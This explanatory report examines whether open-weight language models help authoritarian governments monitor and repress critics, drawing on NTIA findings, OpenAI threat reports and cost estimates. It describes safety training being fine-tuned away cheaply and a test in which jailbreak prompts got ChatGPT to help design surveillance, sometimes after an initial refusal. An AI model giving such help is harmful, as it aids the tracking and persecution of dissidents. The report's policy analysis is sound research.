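# Do open-weight AI models help authoritarian governments watch and repress people?

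## What open weights are and how their added risk is judged

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the company that made it can't see how they use it. A police agency can use a downloaded model to read and sort what the government's critics write without a foreign company seeing this, and a dissident can use the same model to translate a document or draft an appeal without sending the text to someone else's server. Whether open release helps authoritarian governments depends on how much each side gains from it and on what each would have used instead.

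### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A language model turns a prompt into an answer through a very long calculation, and its weights (also called parameters) are the numbers in that calculation. Training adjusts these numbers using a huge body of examples. Developers describe a model's size by its number of parameters, which ranges from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions or more.

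The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through a website or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text and returns text through a hidden procedure, which may include steps before and after the model itself. It defines an open-weight model as one for which the complete weights, a description of the design and enough code to run the model on any input are available. Developers usually keep the training data and training code private, even when they call the model "open source", as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) points out. This hardly matters for surveillance, since a user can run and alter a model without seeing its training data.

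People who download an open-weight model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. This takes far less money and skill than building a model. Fine-tuning can teach a model a neglected language or a specialised task, but it can also remove the refusals that the developer trained in. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reports that researchers stripped the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its performance. Users can also "jailbreak" closed models with prompts written to get round the refusals, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. But a company that hosts its own model can screen what goes in and out, and it can close an account.

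Publishing the weights removes that option. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three places where a downloaded model can run: on the user's own machines, on rented cloud computers, or on a platform that specialises in hosting models. The developer doesn't see the prompts by default in any of them. A hosting platform knows which model it is serving and could help police its use. NTIA adds that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, which can be put under legal pressure. Neither check applies to a state that runs the model on its own servers.

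The developer also cannot take the model back once it is released. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can delete their copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a security ministry is not a casual misuser. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Licences that forbid certain uses are also hard to enforce, because the developer cannot see how the model is used.

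### Marginal risk as a subtraction

None of this establishes that open release makes repression worse. For that one needs the marginal risk, which is a subtraction:

marginal risk = harm with the release − harm without it

An agency that tracks critics with an open-weight model does harm, but the model's release has added little to that harm if the agency would otherwise have tracked the same people with a closed model, or with keyword software and many clerks. The added risk is the difference between the harm that occurs and the harm that would have occurred without the release. Only the actual harm can be observed, even in principle, and most of the disagreement over open models is about what would have happened otherwise.

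NTIA uses three comparisons to judge marginal risk. A risk counts as marginal only if open-weight models raise it above the level that closed models produce and above the level that other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models, produces. If the policy in question would restrict release, the risk must also exceed the level that already published weights produce, because those weights cannot be recalled and a new rule would affect only unpublished models. NTIA cautions that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another one.

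Kapoor and Bommasani, of Princeton and Stanford, and their co-authors offer a longer, six-step procedure adapted from threat modeling in computer security. They did not apply it to state surveillance, which is not among the seven kinds of misuse they survey, but such an application is easy enough to sketch.

| Step | Applied to state surveillance | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who does what, with what resources | A security agency sorts posts by author and topic and picks out people to pursue. It has money, staff and legal powers. | Describable from known cases |
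| 2. Existing risk without open models | Agencies already watch critics with human readers, informers and older software. | Much description, little measurement |
| 3. Existing defences | Closed-model developers can ban accounts. Critics can encrypt messages or leave the country. | Partly known |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | More people found, or the same people found at lower cost, because the weights were public. | Almost none |
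| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Critics can adopt new tools, including open-weight models. | Almost none |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the agency would use if it had no open-weight model. | A matter of assumption |

The conclusion depends on the fourth row, which is empty because agencies do not publish how many people they found with which software, and running a model locally leaves the developer no record. The third row is also unusual. The framework was written with crimes such as fraud or abusive imagery in mind, where the police and courts are part of the defence, but here they work for the government doing the repressing.

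Kapoor and colleagues reached opposite judgments in two cases they worked through. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security holes, because attackers had such tools long before and defenders can use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models let amateurs produce pictures of a chosen person, and developers can enforce guardrails on closed models but not on open ones. Surveillance resembles both cases. States could already monitor people without open models, just as attackers already had their tools. But a ban by a closed model's developer is a real obstacle to misuse, and open weights remove it. The ban only works if the developer notices the misuse, which is hard when the same task is often legitimate. Looking for security holes is often legitimate work, and marketing departments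 routinely sort social media posts by topic, as a state monitoring its critics might.

The same paper checked seven published studies of misuse against its six steps and found six incomplete. Those six could not show that open weights increase the risk, but the paper did not conclude that the dangers were imaginary. It acknowledges that its method does not weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit, so the method cannot by itself settle whether to release a model, and that the method cannot assess dangers nobody has thought of yet.

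### What NTIA found in 2024

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The department's NTIA asked for public comment in February 2024, received 332 responses and published its conclusions that July.

NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* chapter comes closest to the subject of repression. NTIA says open weights could help "countries of concern", the American term for rivals such as China, strengthen their military and intelligence services, "perhaps substantially", with uses including signal detection, target recognition and data processing. Such models cost less and work on networks with poor connections, and American developers "cannot determine when and how" a foreign service uses them. But NTIA also cited a comment from OpenAI, which had caught state-linked hackers using its closed models,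 and inferred that adversaries may choose closed models even when open ones are available. It called the marginal risk to overall military and intelligence research "unknown".

NTIA found mixed assessments of how open models affect disinformation. They let more people produce false content, but some researchers argued that production was never the main constraint and that a campaign's success depends on distribution. Similar reasoning applies to surveillance, though NTIA does not make the comparison. A language model helps a security agency that lacks people to read posts much more than one that lacks officers to knock on doors.

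The report has no risk heading for a government's repression of its own citizens. Its headings under societal risk cover sexual abuse imagery, political deepfakes, disinformation and misinformation, and discrimination. Elsewhere, it says that fake sexual images can discredit journalists and human rights defenders, and that applications built on American open models will not necessarily "preserve democratic values". One line in the final recommendations urges Washington to work with allies so that open models support representation and freedom "rather than autocracy and oppression", but the report gives no analysis to support it. Domestic surveillance could fit under "intelligence", but the chapter weighs intelligence gains as a danger to the United States and does not consider the loss of liberty for people in places like Xinjiang or Minsk.

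NTIA recommended against restricting open weights "at this time" because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance and act if a threshold is crossed, with limits on release among the possible responses. NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to do much of this. Its worked example of a threshold concerns weapons. The scheme allows officials to track repression as well but does not direct them to do so.

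The executive order's definitions leave another gap. The order covered models with at least "tens of billions of parameters", and NTIA treated anything under 10 billion as out of scope, though it acknowledged that many capable open models were smaller. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. NTIA did consider smaller image models, and its firmest finding of marginal risk, on sexual abuse imagery, rests partly on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 860 million parameters. The agency made no similar exception for text models that might be used to sort police files.

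The size limit also affects how marginal risk is calculated. Under the second comparison, a risk that arises equally from models below 10 billion parameters does not count as marginal for larger ones. So if a small open-weight model can already classify posts well enough for a police force, the harm is not counted for either model, because the large one is judged to add nothing and the small one is out of scope.

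### How the answer moves with the baseline

Marginal risk is a sound idea, and almost every commenter who discussed it with NTIA approved of it. But estimates of it depend on the question asked, and people who quote a low figure do not always say which question they asked.

Suppose a security bureau can examine 1,000 accounts a month, and five open-weight models come out one after another, each raising that capacity by 10 per cent over the last. A regulator who compared each model only with the weights already public could approve all five, because none adds more than a tenth. After the fifth release, the bureau can examine 1,611 accounts a month. The total added harm is the sum of the harm added at each of the five steps, even if each step looked small.

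If the five models were equally good and came out in the same week, each would have a marginal risk of zero, because the bureau could switch to another if that one were removed. As a group they would still add risk, because without all five the bureau would be back at 1,000.

The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A company with a finished model should ask how much risk one more release would add. A US legislator should ask how much all future American releases would add, given that existing weights will stay available and Chinese developers will keep publishing theirs. Somebody who wants to know whether open-weight models as a class have helped repressive governments must compare the present with a world that has no such models. That comparison can show a large effect even when the other two show hardly any. NTIA's third comparison suited its task of advising on future restrictions,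 but it cannot answer this broader question about the whole class.

Comparing open models with closed ones requires an estimate of how far the open ones lag, and that estimate has changed over time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lag was roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By October 2025, Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag had fallen to three months on its general capability index. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the lag had averaged four months since January. The average score gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

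Open models can lag further on particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and at about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for cyber, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Lambert's *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) objects to treating the gap as one number, because that hides which capabilities the open models have matched. None of these tests measures surveillance work, so they are only a rough guide to the lag in that area.

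Still, they narrow the possibilities. NTIA called the lag a "policymaking runway", the time a government has between seeing a new ability in a closed model and finding it in an open one. A few months is short for any legislature, and the lag offers no protection from abilities that open models already have. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5, OpenAI's best model in August 2025 (the margins of error overlap). An agency that needs only about that level of general ability can download Kimi K2.6 and run it if it has the hardware. The largest open-weight models need servers that a ministry can buy but a dissident usually cannot.

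## How repressive states use language models, and what open weights add

Security agencies collect far more posts, messages and documents than their staff can read. The main use of language models in surveillance is to process this text quickly, in almost any major language. How much they help a particular agency depends on the rest of its surveillance work, much of which doesn't involve language models.

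### From a post to a police visit

Social media monitoring tools collect posts, sort them by topic or author and report them to a client. A government can order domestic platforms to hand over posts. For posts on foreign platforms, it has to buy the data or scrape it, which means running a program that copies public pages while the platform tries to block the program. A language model can write and repair scraping code, but it can't get private messages from a company that refuses to share them.

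The tool then passes each post to the model with an instruction, perhaps to translate it, identify its topic and check whether it calls for a demonstration. Language models help most at this stage. Older software searched for keywords, so it missed any call to gather that avoided the listed words and flagged every news report that used them. Agencies could also train a classifier, but that took many hand-labelled examples for each topic and language. A language model needs only a written instruction or a few examples, so an official can add a new topic in an afternoon.

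Language models help less with finding out who wrote a post. A model can gather clues about the writer's town or job, but many states can consult a register instead. China has required real-name registration for internet services since at least 2012 (Vesteinsson, 2026, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*). A bill that Turkey's parliament passed in April 2026, ostensibly to keep children off social media, would tie every account to a real name through a government identity portal. Such registers do not cover exiles who post anonymously on foreign platforms, so agencies must rely more on clues in the text to identify them.

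A model can also turn the flagged posts into a daily summary or a profile of one person. People then have to act on the summary or profile. Officers question the person who wrote the posts, visit the family or call the landlord, and courts pass sentence.

Camera networks with face recognition do not need language models. Eleven African countries have spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance systems of this kind. The vendor supplies the cameras, the software and often the control room, and the software compares faces in the footage with a database of photographs. Keeping language model weights private would not have prevented these purchases, although an agency can use a language model to search the records that the cameras produce.

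### What a day of reading costs

As an illustration, suppose a security bureau collects one million posts a day. At 10 seconds a post, human readers would need about 347 eight-hour shifts to read them. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies charge by the million tokens. If the average post has 100 tokens, the model must process 100 million tokens a day. If it gives each post a 10-token label, it must also generate 10 million tokens.

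OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper closed models, at $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. The newer GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50 in October 2026, according to the price tracker CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*. The Chinese company DeepSeek charges RMB 1 and RMB 4 off-peak for its hosted V4.1 Flash, and twice that at peak hours, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). DeepakNess' *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price* gives the off-peak rates in dollars as $0.15 and $0.60. The bureau can also download the weights of a smaller model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B or a Chinese model of similar size, and pay no fee per token.

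| How the bureau reads one million posts | Reading | Writing labels | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, closed service | $20 | $12 | $32 |
| GPT-6 Luna, closed service | $10 | $5 | $15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, hosted, off-peak | $15 | $6 | $21 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, hosted, peak | $30 | $12 | $42 |
| American or Chinese open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, run locally | No fee | No fee | Hardware and electricity |

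The work in the last row needs only modest hardware. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations to process 110 million tokens. A good data-centre graphics card can sustain 100 trillion operations a second, and at that rate would finish in about five hours.

Actual costs would be higher, because the instructions add tokens to every request and many posts contain pictures or video. But even ten times the highest total in the table is $420 a day, while 347 human shifts at only $10 each would cost about $3,470.

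Almost all of that saving comes from using a language model at all, whether open or closed. The choice between the two changes the bill by a few dollars a day, too little to matter to a security ministry. If open weights add something here, it is control over the model. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so a Chinese police unit that uses ChatGPT has to disguise its location and may lose its account during an operation. A unit that runs a model locally avoids both problems. It can also give the model police records that it would never send to an American company, and fine-tune it on its own past cases.

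### Why cheap reading is not enough

The model's mistakes also create work for the bureau. Suppose 1,000 of the million posts come from people organising protests, and the model flags 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It then flags 950 posts correctly and 9,990 incorrectly, so fewer than one flag in eleven is correct. If an officer needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes 228 shifts, about two-thirds of the shifts that using the model saved. If the model wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the other posts, checking would take 41 shifts.

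These error rates are also invented, but they illustrate where a marginal risk might lie. A slightly cheaper model hardly matters to the bureau, whereas a more accurate one could free hundreds of officers. Open weights would add most where they let an agency use a much more accurate model than it could otherwise get. It is far from obvious that a small model anyone can run on one graphics card would do that.

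Even a perfect classifier would not solve all of an autocrat's problems. People who know the police read their posts write less of what they think or switch to jokes and code words, so the state learns less about their discontent. A model trained on censored text may be poor at recognising open criticism, because its training data contains little of it. Junior officials also have reasons to exaggerate their successes, and a model that polishes their reports makes the exaggerations more convincing.

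This argument is strong for a ruler who wants to know what the public thinks, but much weaker for one who mainly wants silence, because arresting the wrong person also frightens the neighbours. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system that links identity cards to physical and behavioural data, has sometimes prompted action on uncertain, probabilistic results, according to research summarised in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026). The system's inaccuracy puts the people it flags in more danger.

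### What OpenAI found on its own service

The best-known case involving an open-weight model comes from OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025). OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Their operators used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, it collected posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms and looked especially for calls to protest over human rights in China. The operators also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify any of these claims.

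A separate account in the group used ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to belong to the tool. The model mentioned most often in the code was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, run through Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models, and could not tell whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code. The case shows that somebody tried to build a monitoring tool around an American open-weight model, but not that the tool worked or that any protester was harmed through it. At 8 billion parameters, the model was also too small for the scope of NTIA's inquiry.

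The operators used ChatGPT, a closed model, to help build software meant to run on Llama, an open-weight one. If Llama's release had been banned, they would still have had ChatGPT's help with coding and other models to run the software on. They were already using the same account to work on code, apparently for analysing malware, that referred to Alibaba's Qwen and an unspecified DeepSeek model.

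OpenAI's October report, *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), describes similar planning but identifies no model that the operators ran themselves. One user wanted promotional material and project plans for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government entity, asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when people classed as high-risk and "Uyghur-related" travelled. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring. The second project would also have needed data that only a state holds, because a language model can't track travellers without the bookings and police files.

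Other users tried to investigate particular critics. One asked who funded an X account hostile to the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the answers.

The fullest account of a working operation is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). A user associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to one draft, 300 operators worked in the user's province alone. The reports described AI systems for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly open-weight models that the teams ran locally. One monthly report claimed that the province's teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, which detects objects in images, but OpenAI could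 not confirm this.

Much of what the user described was transnational repression, a government's surveillance, intimidation or silencing of critics who live abroad. Police cannot arrest an exile in California, so they rely on messages, fake accounts and pressure on relatives. The user described operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, and a forged American court document sent to a social media platform to try to get material removed. In another operation, a team claimed to have used more than 50 fake accounts against one pro-Taiwan account on X. This work consists largely of writing in foreign languages, so a language model is more useful here than in a domestic police operation.

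However, many of the tactics are older than the models. In 2023, before DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, the US Justice Department accused Chinese officers of harassing dissidents abroad with fake accounts and hacking into their livestreams. Such campaigns were already possible without open weights, which may have made them cheaper or larger.

The results were mixed. According to the user's reports, some dissidents posted less or gave up altogether, and OpenAI warned against taking such claims lightly. One unit said it had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them drew over 300 shares or comments. Li Ying, a prominent dissident known as Teacher Li, and two other targets still had active accounts at the end of November 2025.

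By contrast, both operations described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) used ChatGPT itself to produce comments and images. One was probably run by a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. It posed as ordinary Americans complaining that data centres raised their electricity bills. It tried to generate insults against Li, but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks.

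Users in the other operation wrote in the vocabulary of China's public security system. They asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would scrape "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI did not know why these operators chose a closed American model when others relied on Chinese open-weight ones.

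### The users OpenAI never sees

Everyone in these reports used ChatGPT, because OpenAI can investigate only its own users. If ninety of a hundred police units ran only local models and the other ten also used ChatGPT, OpenAI could describe at most those ten. It would learn about local models only if one of the ten mentioned them, as the provincial user did while using ChatGPT to polish a report. No one can work out from OpenAI's cases what share of state surveillance runs on open weights, and a rise in the number of cases might mean only that OpenAI had become better at finding them. OpenAI called its October 2025 findings a "limited snapshot".

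OpenAI also sells access to closed models and competes with the companies that give theirs away, which is a reason to be careful with its wider claims about which kind of release is safer. This commercial interest does not discredit its findings, and several details in the reports match activity that its investigators traced on public websites.

In its March 2024 comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) argued that if the weights of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 had been widely released, it and Microsoft could not have disrupted the state-linked hackers who were using those models. NTIA replied that adversaries might choose closed models anyway.

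OpenAI and NTIA can both be right. OpenAI was describing what a developer can do once it catches someone misusing its model, and NTIA was guessing which model such a person would choose. NTIA based its guess on a period when GPT-4 was well ahead of anything a hacker could download. With a gap of a few months, operators have to weigh the convenience of a closed model against the safety of one that nobody can switch off. The later reports suggest that many use both.

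In October 2025 the law enforcement user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The refusal did little to hinder the operators, but the closed service gave OpenAI a record of what the user submitted. Without that record, the public would not know about the 300 operators or the models they said they were testing. If the user had polished the reports with a local copy of Qwen, OpenAI would have had nothing to publish.

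The comparison with closed models also depends on whether closed models refuse. Hussain, with Nicholas Vincent of Simon Fraser University, tested this on ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026, using 110 requests in seven categories of surveillance. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plainly worded requests and 40 of the 55 that used jailbreak techniques. Some answers began with a refusal but then gave the instructions.

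The researchers developed the requests by trying them on ChatGPT, so the 60 per cent success rate for plain requests may not hold for surveillance requests in general. They tested requests for advice and code, and did not have ChatGPT process millions of posts, where the volume of traffic might expose a customer. Still, the result lowers the estimate of what open weights add at the design stage, because an official who wants help planning a surveillance system can often get it from a closed model just by asking.

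### Repression that needs no language model

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom around the world, recorded a 16th consecutive year of decline in internet freedom in the 2026 edition of its yearly survey, *Freedom on the Net*. Between June 2025 and May 2026, conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries it covered and improved in 8. The decline began around 2011, more than a decade before Meta released the first Llama model, so language models cannot have started it, though they may have contributed since.

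The worst abuses in the survey relied on much blunter tools. Vesteinsson reports that Iran's authorities answered the protests of January 2026 by killing thousands of people, imprisoning around 50,000 and shutting down nearly all internet access for 20 days. From February, after the United States and Israel attacked the country, they cut most of the population off again for about 88 days. Russia passed a law that lets its security service shut down the internet on a presidential decree. Some of the Iranian prisoners had only criticised the authorities or supported the protesters on social media, but the survey does not identify what software, if any, was used to find their posts.

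Vesteinsson says little about AI as a surveillance tool and does not discuss open weights. The essay's section on AI deals mainly with laws on chatbots for children, sexual images, labelling and impersonation. Its only remark on models and authoritarian states is that AI models can reinforce censorship by governments such as those of Russia and China.

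## Whether China needs American open models, and how US opinion changed

In 2023 and 2024, much of the American debate about open weights concerned Meta, whose Llama models were the best-known ones that anyone could download. Critics asked why an American company should give its models to China. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded in July 2024 with an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, released alongside Llama 3.1. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, that it would mainly hurt allies and small users, and that openness would keep the United States ahead.

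### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Zuckerberg wrote that America's adversaries were good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies could not prevent theft. His point about size is still nearly true. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

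But a government that steals a model has every reason to keep it to itself, whereas a published model is immediately available to every police force in the world. China's Ministry of State Security might well break into an American data centre, but a provincial police bureau that wants to sort social media posts will not. Zuckerberg's argument requires closure to fail against everyone, and the risk of theft shows only that it could fail against a determined intelligence service.

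Chinese developers also found an easier method than theft, called distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This requires only an account with the closed service. In April 2026, President Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios accused groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale (AP, 2026). In July the administration accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Anthropic believes that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, though not past them. If that is right, closed models do leak, as Zuckerberg said, but through customer accounts rather than theft.

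Events in June 2026 tested his prediction about who would suffer from closure. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreigner, even one inside the United States, could use its closed models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. The government has since removed the controls, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). No official could have cut customers off from a model they had already downloaded. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the policy analyst Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would now lean towards Chinese open-weight models.

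So allies did lose something. But Khan's prediction also reflects a change since 2024. Zuckerberg expected startups and universities to go without if American companies closed their models, but today they can download a Chinese model instead. Closing American models would therefore hurt them less now than it would have then, while doing more damage to American influence.

The claim that openness keeps the United States ahead has the weakest support. The American companies that lead overall sell mostly closed models, and China took the lead in open ones while Meta was publishing Llama. Zuckerberg also became more cautious, writing in July 2025 that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). Openness did not keep America's rivals behind, though it may have helped American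 research in ways that model rankings don't measure.

### What Chinese researchers took from Llama

Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already told NTIA in April 2024 that China was benefiting from Meta's open models. Withers (2024) wrote in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama to build models that performed about as well. A model's architecture is the structure of its calculations, and training sets the numbers used in them, called weights. The Beijing company 01.AI used Llama's architecture for its Yi-34B model in November 2023 but trained its own weights. Withers thought that such know-how could matter for longer than any one set of weights, since better releases soon replace old ones. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, likewise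 found that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's models.

Withers also argued that open release favours whichever country is behind, because both sides can download the same model but the one with weaker models of its own gains more from it. He saw one possible advantage for Washington, since rivals might come to depend on good American models and neglect their own research. He therefore suggested encouraging the spread of models near or slightly ahead of China's, and discouraging it for the most advanced. If Kimi K3 is the measure of what China has, American companies following that advice could now publish almost anything except their very best models.

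That November, Reuters reported the case that attracted the most attention. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some from the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. The researchers had fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 100,000 military dialogue records to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military users' questions. They wrote that it beat some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put the tool into service.

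Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Its licence forbade military use and espionage, but Meta could hardly enforce it. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and doubted that the work had achieved much.

Pineau may have been right about the quality, but military researchers were still able to take an American model and ignore its terms. They may not have needed it, because Alibaba had published a Chinese model of about the same size, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, in September 2023, before the ChatBIT paper appeared in June 2024.

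Pomfret and Pang also briefly mention a paper that bears more directly on repression. It described using Llama for "intelligence policing", to process large amounts of data and help police make decisions. The paper and the Llama-based monitoring code that OpenAI found in the Peer Review case are evidence that people working on Chinese policing turned to an American model while Llama was the obvious choice. By 2025, the provincial reports that OpenAI described mentioned DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 instead. These are only a handful of documents, but one would expect this change once good Chinese models were available.

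### The models China has now

In January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek published R1, a capable "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem before answering. Its release led investors to question how much expensive hardware AI would need, and the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Withers had expected rising costs and secrecy to widen the gap between open models and the best closed ones. The gap narrowed instead, in large part because of Chinese companies.

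By September 2026, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that within a day of its release, Kimi K3 had passed Anthropic's Fable 5 on a prominent leaderboard for building the visible parts of websites. No Chinese model had done this before, though the leaderboard covers only one kind of task.

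The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, reports that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that people have since made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures don't measure police use, and OpenRouter cannot count requests to models run locally. But a Chinese agency no longer needs American companies to release open models, and the next Llama would add one more option to the several it already has.

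### Chips matter more for training than for reading posts

Withers objected that open weights get round America's controls on advanced chips, because a laboratory can download a model that it lacks the hardware to train. The objection makes sense because training a model takes vastly more computing than using it. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, compared with two when the model reads. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives:

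6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The hypothetical bureau needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a day to label a million posts. At that rate, it would take some 1,100 years to use as much computing as Meta used to train the model. The graphics card that can process a day's posts in five hours would need about 230 years to do the training. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training for free.

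Memory isn't much of an obstacle for small models either. At 16 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one card. Kimi K3, even at four bits per parameter, would need eighteen 80-gigabyte cards for its weights alone. Chip controls can slow the training of the most powerful models and limit how many copies of them a government can run. They can't do much to stop police from running a small model that sorts posts, because it needs so few chips, and older or smuggled ones will do.

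In its July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic said its main worry was that authoritarian governments would build models more powerful than America's and use them for military superiority or "incredibly deep repression of their own people". It called open release "irrelevant" to that danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and hands to the security services. Its main remedy is to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it sells closed models and competes with Chinese companies, but its reasoning is sound for surveillance that would need a frontier model. That reasoning has little bearing on the monitoring that police can already do with models that run on one graphics card.

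People disagree about whether the chip controls achieve even their own goal. Anthropic argues that China cannot overtake the United States without American chips. The Lawfare analysis points out that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions, and suggests that trying to deny China chips may have sped up its progress. A narrowing gap doesn't prove that the controls failed, because it might have narrowed faster without them. Washington has also applied the controls inconsistently. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July.

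The chip shortage may even have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that a company with few chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own hardware. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also notes that those people then pay for the computing. If they are right, a policy meant to hold back Chinese AI has also helped make Chinese models available to other governments.

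### Governments that train no models of their own

China was always likely to build its own models, so good open-weight models could make a larger difference to poorer authoritarian governments that were unlikely to do so. In 2023, Llama would have been an obvious choice for them. Now their interior ministries can download Chinese models such as Qwen or DeepSeek, so American restrictions on future releases would have little effect on them.

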